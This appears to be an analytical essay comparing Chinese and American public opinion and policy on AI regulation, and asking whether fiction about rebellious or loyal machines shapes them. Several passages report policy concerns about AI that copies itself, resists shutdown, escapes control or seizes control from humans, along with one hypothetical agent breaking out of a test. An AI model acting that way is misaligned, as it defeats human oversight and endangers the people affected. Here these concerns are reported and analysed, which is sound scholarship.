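People who distrust AI can want different things from their government. Some want a label on every chatbot, some want the whole industry to stop, and some want no new rules because they distrust officials even more. A pollster who asks only whether AI should be regulated cannot tell these people apart. The table lists five kinds of rule and what surveys should show if stories drive opinion.

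| Kind of rule | Example | What the story-based view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | A company must tell customers when they are talking to a machine | Little difference between China and the United States |
| Protection of companion chatbot users | An app must keep children out or warn about dependence | Less support in China |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | An army may not use weapons that choose their own targets | More support in the United States |
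| Slowing or banning advanced AI | Developers must stop until a regulator is satisfied | Much more support in the United States |
| State guidance of industry | The government sets goals for AI and steers companies towards them | More support in China |

In stories about rebellious AI, people stay safe by keeping weapons away from the machine or by never building it. Audiences who absorbed that lesson should favour limits on autonomous weapons and advanced AI. Audiences who learned that machines are loyal should see less need for these limits, and should welcome government help for companies trying to put a robot in every home.

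The prediction about chatbots is less certain. People who expect AI to be a loyal friend may see nothing to protect users from, but people who expect AI to revolt may not worry about a chatbot that is merely too pleasant. State guidance is also a poor test, because the institutional view predicts high support for it in China too. Questions about weapons and bans are the best tests.

### Labels and chatbots

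Disclosure rules are popular almost everywhere. In Ipsos's 2025 survey of 30 countries, 79% of people agreed that products and services using AI should have to disclose it, and Stanford HAI reports that this view was common to all 30. China was apparently not one of them, since Ipsos supplied its Chinese figures separately.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), the full report on Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey, includes China. Between 86% and 88% of all respondents supported each of three remedies for AI-generated misinformation: laws against spreading it, stricter fact-checking by media companies, and ways for people to recognise AI-made content. In China, 86% wanted laws and action of this kind. The story-based view predicts this similarity, but so does common sense, because few people anywhere want to be fooled.

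Hardly any pollsters have asked about protecting the users of companion chatbots. The closest American evidence is in *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen. It reports that 81% of likely voters think Congress should not stop states from making their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. This result does not directly measure support for rules on companion chatbots.

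A 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google asked people how excited they were about using AI for companionship. Of the countries surveyed, which did not include China, the United States had the largest share who were not excited at all (36%). These answers are a poor guide to which rules people support, because someone who would never talk to a chatbot may not care how the government regulates it, and a parent who enjoys using one may still want strict rules for her child's.

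### Weapons that choose their own targets

The best direct comparison of China and the United States concerns autonomous weapons. In December 2020, Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed using these weapons, 21% supported it and 17% were unsure. The question did not use the phrase "killer robots", but Young and Carpenter's experiment suggests the phrase would have made little difference.

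Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that opposition to lethal autonomous weapons was 53% in China, 55% in the United States and 56% in Britain. Ipsos interviewed between 500 and 1,000 people in each country, which gives a margin of error of three or four points, so the poll shows no real difference between the three. Opposition varied far more within Europe, from 47% in France to 76% in Sweden, although audiences in both countries have seen the same Hollywood films about robots.

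Americans were no more opposed than people in China to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill, even though people in China trust AI far more. This counts against the story-based view, because these weapons are as close as real technology comes to the Terminator. The reasons people gave also offer the view little support, since none requires the weapon to rebel. Of those opposed, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures.

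The Chinese figure is less reliable than the others. Only 18 of the 28 samples represented the general population, and China's was probably among the other ten, whose respondents were richer and had better internet access. Amnesty International USA reported that 60% of Chinese respondents were opposed in the 2018 poll. The seven-point fall over two years is larger than sampling error would usually produce, so either opinion changed or Ipsos reached a different mix of people. Even so, neither poll shows that the Chinese public is comfortable with such weapons.

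American opinion looked similar in March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026). This question differs from Ipsos's because software can select a target and leave a soldier to decide whether to fire.

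### Pauses and bans

More Americans worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will be too strict. In a 2025 survey across all 50 states, 41% of respondents said federal rules on AI would not go far enough, 27% said they would go too far, and about a third were unsure. Stanford HAI reports that worry about weak rules was more common than worry about excessive rules in every state. Worry about weak rules was most common among people aged 65 and over (51%), and political party made little difference.

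These answers do not show which rules people want. Someone who says federal rules will not go far enough may want a ban on superintelligence or a label on advertisements, or may just have a low opinion of Congress.

Polls on slowing or stopping AI are more specific, but the results depend heavily on the choices pollsters offer:

- When the choice was between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 registered voters chose care, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported for Fox News.
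- In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits.
- In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it.
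- In June 2026, most of 1,007 likely voters preferred measures to make AI safe over either an outright ban or no rules at all, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).

The last two results are compatible, because the same voter could support a single bill as better than nothing and still choose a middle option when offered one. Support for a ban is therefore broad but probably not very firm, and most Americans seem to want developers to slow down and prove their products safe.

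The bill in the September poll defines superintelligence partly by an ability to resist human attempts to shut it down, which is close to the rebel frame. Support for the bill could therefore reflect fear of a revolt. But 70% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and people who fear for their jobs could want a pause for that reason alone.

### Who wants to slow AI down

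*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines which Americans favour these limits, using 1,099 adults' answers to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey ran from May to July 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. On scales from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for banning advanced AI, both a little above the midpoint. The proposed bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient machines.

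Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Bullock and colleagues found that, among people of similar age, income, politics and trust in institutions, those whose perceived risk was 1.6 points higher scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and nearly one point higher on support for bans. People who trusted AI more were less supportive of both. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing development, but no more or less supportive of bans.

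Bullock and colleagues also conclude that trust in government increases support for regulation, but that finding is fragile. Their measure of trust combines three questions, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone can believe that governments have this power and still expect them to use it badly. The combined score had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01). A positive link appeared only when the researchers compared people who trusted companies and AI equally. Answers to the one question directly about trust in governments correlated negatively with support for both policies, probably because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI.

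The story-based view depends on the link between perceived risk and support for bans, but that link doesn't show where the perceived risk came from. The risk score averages responses to four statements. Respondents agreed most that AI may harm future generations (5.07) and people in the United States (4.94), and least that it is likely to cause human extinction (3.86, just below the midpoint). If films drive support for bans, believing that AI is likely to cause extinction should predict that support better than fear of personal harm does. Researchers could test this with the survey data, which are public.

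### What "policy support" meant in China

In November 2017, Cui and Wu surveyed 738 Chinese internet users online about AI policy. On scales from 1 to 5, perceived risk averaged 3.22, perceived benefit 3.90 and policy support 4.01. These figures describe a different period, five years before chatbots like ChatGPT, but they show how easily a reader can misinterpret policy support.

An average of 4.01 could suggest a public eager to restrain AI. But the score combines four statements:

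- The Chinese government should issue policies to guide AI development.
- There should be an international treaty to manage AI development.
- Scientists should have an agreement to regulate AI research.
- There should be policies to guide AI's commercial development.

An investor who wants subsidies and a philosopher who wants limits could both agree with the first and last statements. The statements about the treaty and the scientists' agreement are closer to restraint, but they involve different authorities. The score thus mixes state guidance of industry with limits on the technology, and nobody can separate the two using the published average. The risk score has a similar flaw because one of its four statements is only that AI will change people's standard of living, which an optimist would also accept.

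Respondents probably thought of AI policy as something that would help AI develop. People with more negative feelings about AI saw more risk in it but supported AI policy less. If they had taken "policy" to mean restriction, they should have supported it more, as worried Americans did in the AIMS survey.

Cui and Wu also asked how often people used different media to follow AI. The table shows how strongly use of each medium was linked to people's views, with 0 meaning no link. The figures account for age, gender, education, income and several attitudes to AI and science.

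| Medium | Perceived benefit | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Television | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| WeChat | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Newspapers | −0.16 | −0.25 |

Weibo use was not reliably linked to either, and none of the four media was reliably linked to perceived risk. Cui and Wu suggest that newspaper articles encourage readers to think critically, while television and WeChat amplify the official enthusiasm. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may also prefer to follow it on television and WeChat. Either way, the differences fit the institutional view, but they were modest. Media use accounted for about 6% of the variation in policy support.

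### Newer Chinese figures and what they leave out

The most useful recent figures come from the Melbourne and KPMG survey. In China, 63% of respondents said AI regulation was needed, compared with an average of 70% across all 47 countries. Country figures ranged from 48% in India to 86% in Finland. The Chinese result may be a little low because the sample contained so many graduates, who tend to earn more. Across all countries, only 54% of high earners thought regulation was necessary, compared with more than 70% of everyone else.

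People in China and the United States differ much more over whether existing rules are good enough. In China, 69% thought current laws and safeguards were sufficient to make AI safe, compared with 29% in the United States. People in China were also the most likely of any nationality to know of laws or policies on AI in their own country, at 49%, compared with below 17% in the United States.

Respondents' caution and their tendency to agree with statements may have raised the 69%. But that tendency should also have raised the share who thought regulation was needed, and that share was below average.

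The University of Melbourne and KPMG also asked who should regulate AI. In most countries, the most popular answer was international law. The summary of the Chinese results instead emphasises government oversight, an independent regulator, and joint regulation with industry. This suggests that many people in China see regulation as a joint task for officials and companies, which is close to state guidance.

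These questions don't show what people in China think about a pause, a ban on superintelligence or protection for chatbot users. No published survey seems to have used the same questions on those subjects with representative samples in both countries. The claim that Americans want to stop advanced AI and people in China do not is therefore plausible but untested.

### Trust in the regulator

In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country and below the average of 54%. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%). The published chart omits China, although Stanford HAI's charts on excitement and nervousness include Chinese figures from the same survey.

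Pew asked Americans a similar question within the same few weeks and found more trust. Poushter and colleagues report that 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The wording may explain some of the difference, because a person can trust "the United States" more readily than "the government". Unlike the survey across the states, Pew's found a partisan gap, which fiction cannot easily explain. Two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic.

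Voters trust state governments over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, according to Public Citizen.

The nearest Chinese evidence is a question in a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey about whether people had confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. China was among six countries where between 65% and 90% of people had at least moderate confidence, while at least half of Americans had little. But developing AI is different from regulating it, and a government that does both may be tempted to regulate its own projects too lightly.

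The next table shows how patchy the evidence is.

| Survey | Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Wu, 2017 | Support for AI policy (average, from 1 to 5) | 4.01 | Not asked |
| Human Rights Watch, 2020 | Opposition to autonomous weapons | 53% | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2023 | Support for banning advanced AI (average, from 1 to 7) | Not asked | 4.71 |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | Current rules are enough to make AI safe | 69% | 29% |
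| Ipsos, 2025 | Trust in own government to regulate AI responsibly | Not in the published chart | 31% |
| Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | Trust in own country to regulate AI effectively | Not asked | 44% |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Support for a pause and a ban on superintelligence | Not asked | 68% |

### Wanting rules for a technology one trusts

In China, 68% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 63% said regulation was needed, so at least 31% must have held both views. The views are compatible, because trust can depend on regulation. People use lifts without worrying because they assume that an inspector has checked the cable, and they would be alarmed if the government abolished inspections.

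Across the 47 countries, 83% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as monitoring, human oversight and laws on responsible use. The Chinese parents who let their children have AI toys because they expect the government to keep out harmful ones reason the same way.

People can therefore support regulation for opposite reasons. An American may call for it because he distrusts AI and believes nobody is in charge of it, while a woman in Chengdu may call for it because she trusts AI and wants the conditions for that trust to continue. This also explains why trust reduced support for slowing or banning AI in the AIMS survey without making all rules unpopular, since a ban takes the technology away while an inspection makes it easier to use.

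This reasoning would explain why confidence in rules and organisations predicts trust so strongly in Gillespie and colleagues' model, where its weight is 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risk. But the direction of cause and effect is uncertain, because people who already like AI may assume that the rules are adequate. Finding out would require an experiment that varies what people believe about the rules. For instance, researchers could show everyone the same medical chatbot and tell only half of them, truthfully, that a regulator had approved it.

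If confidence in the rules produces trust in AI, it would help explain Japan's low trust, which fits neither main account well. Only 23% of people there think current safeguards are adequate, and 32% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly.

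## How fiction enters law and policy

Fiction could influence laws in three ways. A story could frighten or charm voters, who then press politicians for rules. Campaigners could use a familiar image, such as the Terminator, to win attention for a cause. Officials could also take ideas from what they watch and read. Films could therefore influence laws without changing public opinion much, because only a few people write laws and any of them may have seen the films.

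A mention of Frankenstein in a legal text is weak evidence for any of these routes, since a politician can add the reference after lawyers have finished the draft. If fiction worked through voters, people would become more afraid after a story spread, and politicians would notice and pass a law that addressed that particular fear. If it worked through officials, they would change a decision after seeing a film, or a clause would resemble the plot even though no adviser had proposed it. If it worked through campaigners, journalists or diplomats would respond differently to the same campaign with and without the fictional image.

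The route through voters seems weak because experiments and surveys have found that fiction has only small effects on opinion. The other two routes could work even if public opinion never changed.

### A resolution that begins with Frankenstein

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by more than three to one to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for rules on robots, according to the Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The first recital (a clause giving reasons) in the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot as signs that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. The draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), already opened this way.

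Much of the resolution is about who pays when a robot hurts someone, a problem lawyers would have had to deal with even if the stories in the recital had never been written. Under a 1985 directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the link between them. Suppose a care robot with no manufacturing defect learns from its patients to lift people quickly, and breaks a man's rib. The man may get nothing from its maker. The Parliament's other requests, such as a register of advanced robots and a "black box" to record the logic behind their decisions, also address problems that would exist without those stories.

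The resolution also cites Asimov's laws, but it treats them as duties for the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Another paragraph calls for humans to have control over intelligent machines "at all times", which fits the rebel frame. The same paragraph also asks for special attention to the emotional bonds that children, old people and people with disabilities may form with robots. The Parliament was therefore worried about people becoming too attached to robots as well as about robots disobeying. The resolution does not cover the robots most like the Terminator. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who led the work on it, told the robotics website Robohub that it excluded robots used as weapons and dealt only with civil uses.

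Fiction may have had more influence on a proposal to consider making some robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. RENFORCE Blog (2018), a law blog at Utrecht University, describes an open letter against the proposal in which Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, objected to its reliance on science fiction. If Nevejans was right, the stories mattered because they made both loyal and rebellious robots look like people. But lawyers also had a model from outside fiction, since companies are legal persons and can pay damages. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, did not make any machine a legal person.

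Nevejans had also written *European civil law rules in robotics* (2016), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. It contrasts a Western fear of artificial creatures, rooted in tales such as the Golem, with the very positive image of robots that Astro Boy gave people in the Far East. The theory that stories shape attitudes to robots can influence policy even if it is wrong, because an official who believes that Europeans have inherited a fear of robots may write rules to reassure them.

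### A president watches a film

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend in the summer of 2023. Its villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that has escaped control and sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him. Reed told the Associated Press, whose story ran in Fortune (2023), that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and two days later another Fortune article said the film had "helped inspire" it.

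Reed claimed less than that, and allowed that Biden was already worried. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, nine months before the film opened. Biden had also heard from scientists, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who talked about using AI to explain the origins of the universe.

The evidence of a film's influence is much better for an earlier president, Ronald Reagan. In June 1983 he saw *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked his top general whether this could really happen. The general told him a week later that the problem was worse than Reagan had thought. The inquiry led in 1984 to a presidential directive on the security of government computers.

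Nothing comparable connects the Entity to a particular clause in Biden's order. The order required leading developers to share the results of safety tests, and it also covered biased decisions, the theft of AI models, and chemical and biological weapons. The part about AI that evades human control is closest to the film, but AI researchers had been warning about that for years. Reed's story suggests only that the film may have made Biden feel more urgency.

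When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he rescinded the order. Americans' taste in films had not changed between the two presidencies, so something else must explain the reversal, most obviously the change of party and advisers.

### What campaigners borrow

To study how science fiction enters the campaign against autonomous weapons, Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She was interested in "constitutive" theories, in which fiction helps to define what people are discussing, rather than pushing them towards a decision. For example, even without frightening anyone, a film could influence whether diplomats think of a missile that picks its own target as a kind of landmine, soldier or robot. A landmine suggests a ban, a soldier suggests training and courts martial, and a robot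 suggests an off switch.

The campaigners used science fiction. Carpenter cites two articles that Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published in 2014: "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Critics accused the campaigners of scaremongering. Carpenter replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the label "killer robots" could hardly be a scare tactic, since her survey had found that it didn't change opinion. One reader worried instead that the phrase would remind people of the Terminator and make a serious subject seem silly.

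Carpenter, apparently replying under the post herself, wrote that her conversations with campaigners suggested the label "was always more about engaging the media". She thought this had worked, but gave no figures. Press coverage can bring a subject to a minister's attention even if it changes no reader's mind. But campaigners against landmines won a treaty in 1997 without a famous monster. A better test would compare the press coverage of several disarmament campaigns of similar size before and after they adopted a striking image.

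Governments also use these images. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and warned that the dystopia in "the American film The Terminator" could come true. Tencent News published his remarks in Chinese and English. As background, Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reports that the Pentagon had cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified work and had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its model be used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

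Rivalry with the United States explains Jiang's remark better than any fear the film might have caused. He was attacking American policy and used an American film to do it. He must also have expected Chinese readers to recognise the film, which counts against the idea that stories of rebellious AI belong to the West.

### Companions in China's national plans

Some scholars think stories matter most when governments build them into plans. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a good future, achieved through science and technology, that many people share, institutions support and leaders display in public. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, where people expected the state to do different things with it. The US government presented itself as the regulator that would contain a dangerous technology,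 while in South Korea nuclear power stood for national development.

A novel could contribute to an imaginary if officials put its vision into plans and budgets and the public came to expect it. China has at least the official plans, and its industrial policy now has a place for something like Iron Egg, the helpful robot in *Little Smarty*. In an article on companion chatbots, Dong and Wang (2026) quote the 2017 national AI plan, which called for digital assistants capable of emotional interaction, and a 2025 State Council document that calls on companies to develop "companion" applications faster.

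There are also practical reasons for this. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that the Communist Party hopes AI can help with falling prices and an ageing population. An official worried about lonely pensioners can see the use of a machine that talks to them without being influenced by fiction.

The concept can also lead to circular reasoning. If a scholar infers China's vision of the future from its AI plans, the scholar cannot then use that vision to explain the plans. Independent evidence might come from interviews with the drafters or from early drafts that mention particular stories. Scholars also need separate evidence that the public shares the vision, because a plan shows only what officials want people to hope for.

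### Whether a companion culture regulates lightly

China has imposed many rules on companion chatbots, although the story-based view suggests that a country where people love loyal machines and the government promotes them would impose few.

On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The final version, which the regulator issued with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. It does not cover customer service, study aids or work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties article by article.

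For comparison, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The table describes the law as passed.

| Subject | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the companion is a machine | To all users, with further reminders for anyone who seems dependent | If a reasonable person could take it for a human, and to all known minors |
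| Long sessions | A reminder after every two hours, for everyone | A reminder at least every three hours, for known minors |
| Children | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, and parental consent for other companions under 14 | Measures against sexually explicit images and sexual encouragement |
| Risk of suicide | The company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | The company must have a protocol and refer users to crisis services |
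| Dependence | Companies may not aim to replace social contact or cause addiction | No general ban |
| Official checks | A safety assessment before launch, and again at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and suspension of the service | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

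China imposes stricter duties than other governments on almost every point. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that from 2 August 2026 the EU requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. China's fines are small for a large company, but an order to suspend the service could ruin one.

The Chinese rules both promote and restrict AI companions. Article 6, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), encourages companies to expand the orderly use of AI companions in caring for children and keeping old people company. Article 8 forbids companies to flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

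This is the fear Cave and Dihal call alienation, in which a machine does harm by being too pleasing. People who take companions seriously may see that danger sooner than people who would never use one. A defender of the story-based view could therefore say that a companion culture regulates companions strictly because people there expect many to love them. That is plausible, but the view could then explain either light or strict rules, so neither would be evidence for it.

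Incidents involving chatbots offer a more direct explanation for these rules than fiction does. In a commentary on China's draft rules, Jia and Long (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, cite media reports of extreme incidents involving humanlike chatbots and write that these made regulation more urgent. California's legislators acted after parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. An official quoted by CGTN (2026) gave users' mental well-being and national security as reasons for the Chinese rules.

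Institutions explain much of the rest. The Chinese rules ban content that endangers the state or violates "socialist core values", as Chinese internet rules commonly do, and they add to an existing system of filings and security reviews. In California, where such disputes often go to court, injured users can sue. The December draft of the Chinese rules, as published by Huanqiu, included a promise to prevent "abuse and loss of control". The same article of the final rules omits the phrase and refers instead to encouraging services to aim for good. Even in the draft, the phrase may have referred only to keeping the industry under control.

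Dong and Wang support the rules but think they protect too few people. The rules give special protection to children and old people but not, for example, to a severely depressed man of 35. Dong and Wang would add mental health to the criteria.

### Official fears of losing control

Chinese officials also worry about machines that rebel. In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, with its own English translation. The framework's list of risks from future AI includes systems that copy themselves, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans", a scenario familiar from Hollywood films.

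A second version of the framework followed in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and with help from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer describe a new appendix that puts human control first in a list of principles for trustworthy AI. It recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework is not binding, and loss of control is only one of the nearly thirty risks it covers. China's binding AI rules have mainly concerned political content. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control, so the party has reason to worry even without the influence of films.

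The subject has since reached senior leaders. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to keep AI safe and controllable, according to RIA Novosti (2026). In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese interest in warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI could escape control and even cause human extinction, and reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. Experts can exchange such warnings even if they grew up with different stories.

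That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks of AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Chen called for a comprehensive risk control system soon. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) connects this with the healthy development of a technology at the centre of global competition, which implies that China should keep building AI while it prepares for the risks.

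Some American legislators drafted a bill that proposes a ban to deal with machines that might resist being shut down, and Data for Progress asked voters about it. The Chinese framework responds to the same risk by proposing a better shutdown switch. China's rules on AI companions let companies sell these products, but the rules regulate how the products behave.

This contrast gives the story-based view some support, since "never build it" is the lesson of many rebel stories. But the bill is only a proposal, and in November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If national stories determined national policy, each president should have taken the other's position. Rivalry between the two countries fits their positions better. A government that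 believes it is ahead may expect global rules to slow it down, while one that is catching up may see them as a way to gain influence.

The best systematic comparison of official concerns is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In April 2024, the researchers collected 44 documents (30 Chinese and 14 American), including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new AI models, and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or kind of rule each discussed, then judged how far the two countries agreed.

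| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Fragile systems, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Audits, licences, watermarks, tests of AI models |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability |

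Most of the concerns that China and the United States share are about ordinary failures of technology, such as a system that breaks down or that nobody can explain. Even when they agreed on a danger, they sometimes classified it differently. One Chinese test of AI models classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much an AI would help someone build a weapon.

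One result does favour the story-based view. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in the Chinese documents about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but far more in the American ones. Timing explains part of the difference, because they finished their analysis before TC260 published its first framework. The choice of documents also matters, because the only American companies in the sample were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which write about this risk more than most companies do. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump later rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also settled coding disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often their coders agreed.

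### What stories could still explain

A defender of the story-based view can reasonably reply that an incident does not determine how lawmakers respond. After a teenager's death, a legislature could pay for more school counsellors, restrict access to guns or regulate chatbots. It is more likely to consider regulating chatbots if its members already have a picture of a machine that wins someone's trust and leads them astray. The same applies to experts, many of whom read science fiction before they read computer science. On this view, fiction influences which events people see as warnings, and its influence might not be visible in any draft law or policy.

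Carpenter's interest in how fiction defines a problem fits this reply, which may well be right. But the reply applies equally to Beijing and Washington. Chinese officials have written about machines seizing control, and one has quoted *The Terminator*. If stories shape what officials notice, they may better explain why the two governments share some fears than why their citizens differ so much in their trust in AI.

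Researchers could test the reply by comparing incidents that did similar damage but differ in how much they resemble a film. Suppose one AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company's computers, while another wrongly cancels thousands of people's insurance. If legislators respond quickly to the escape and ignore the cancellations, familiar plots may be influencing them. But the researchers would have to allow for a more sensible motive, because an escape may be a sign of worse to come.
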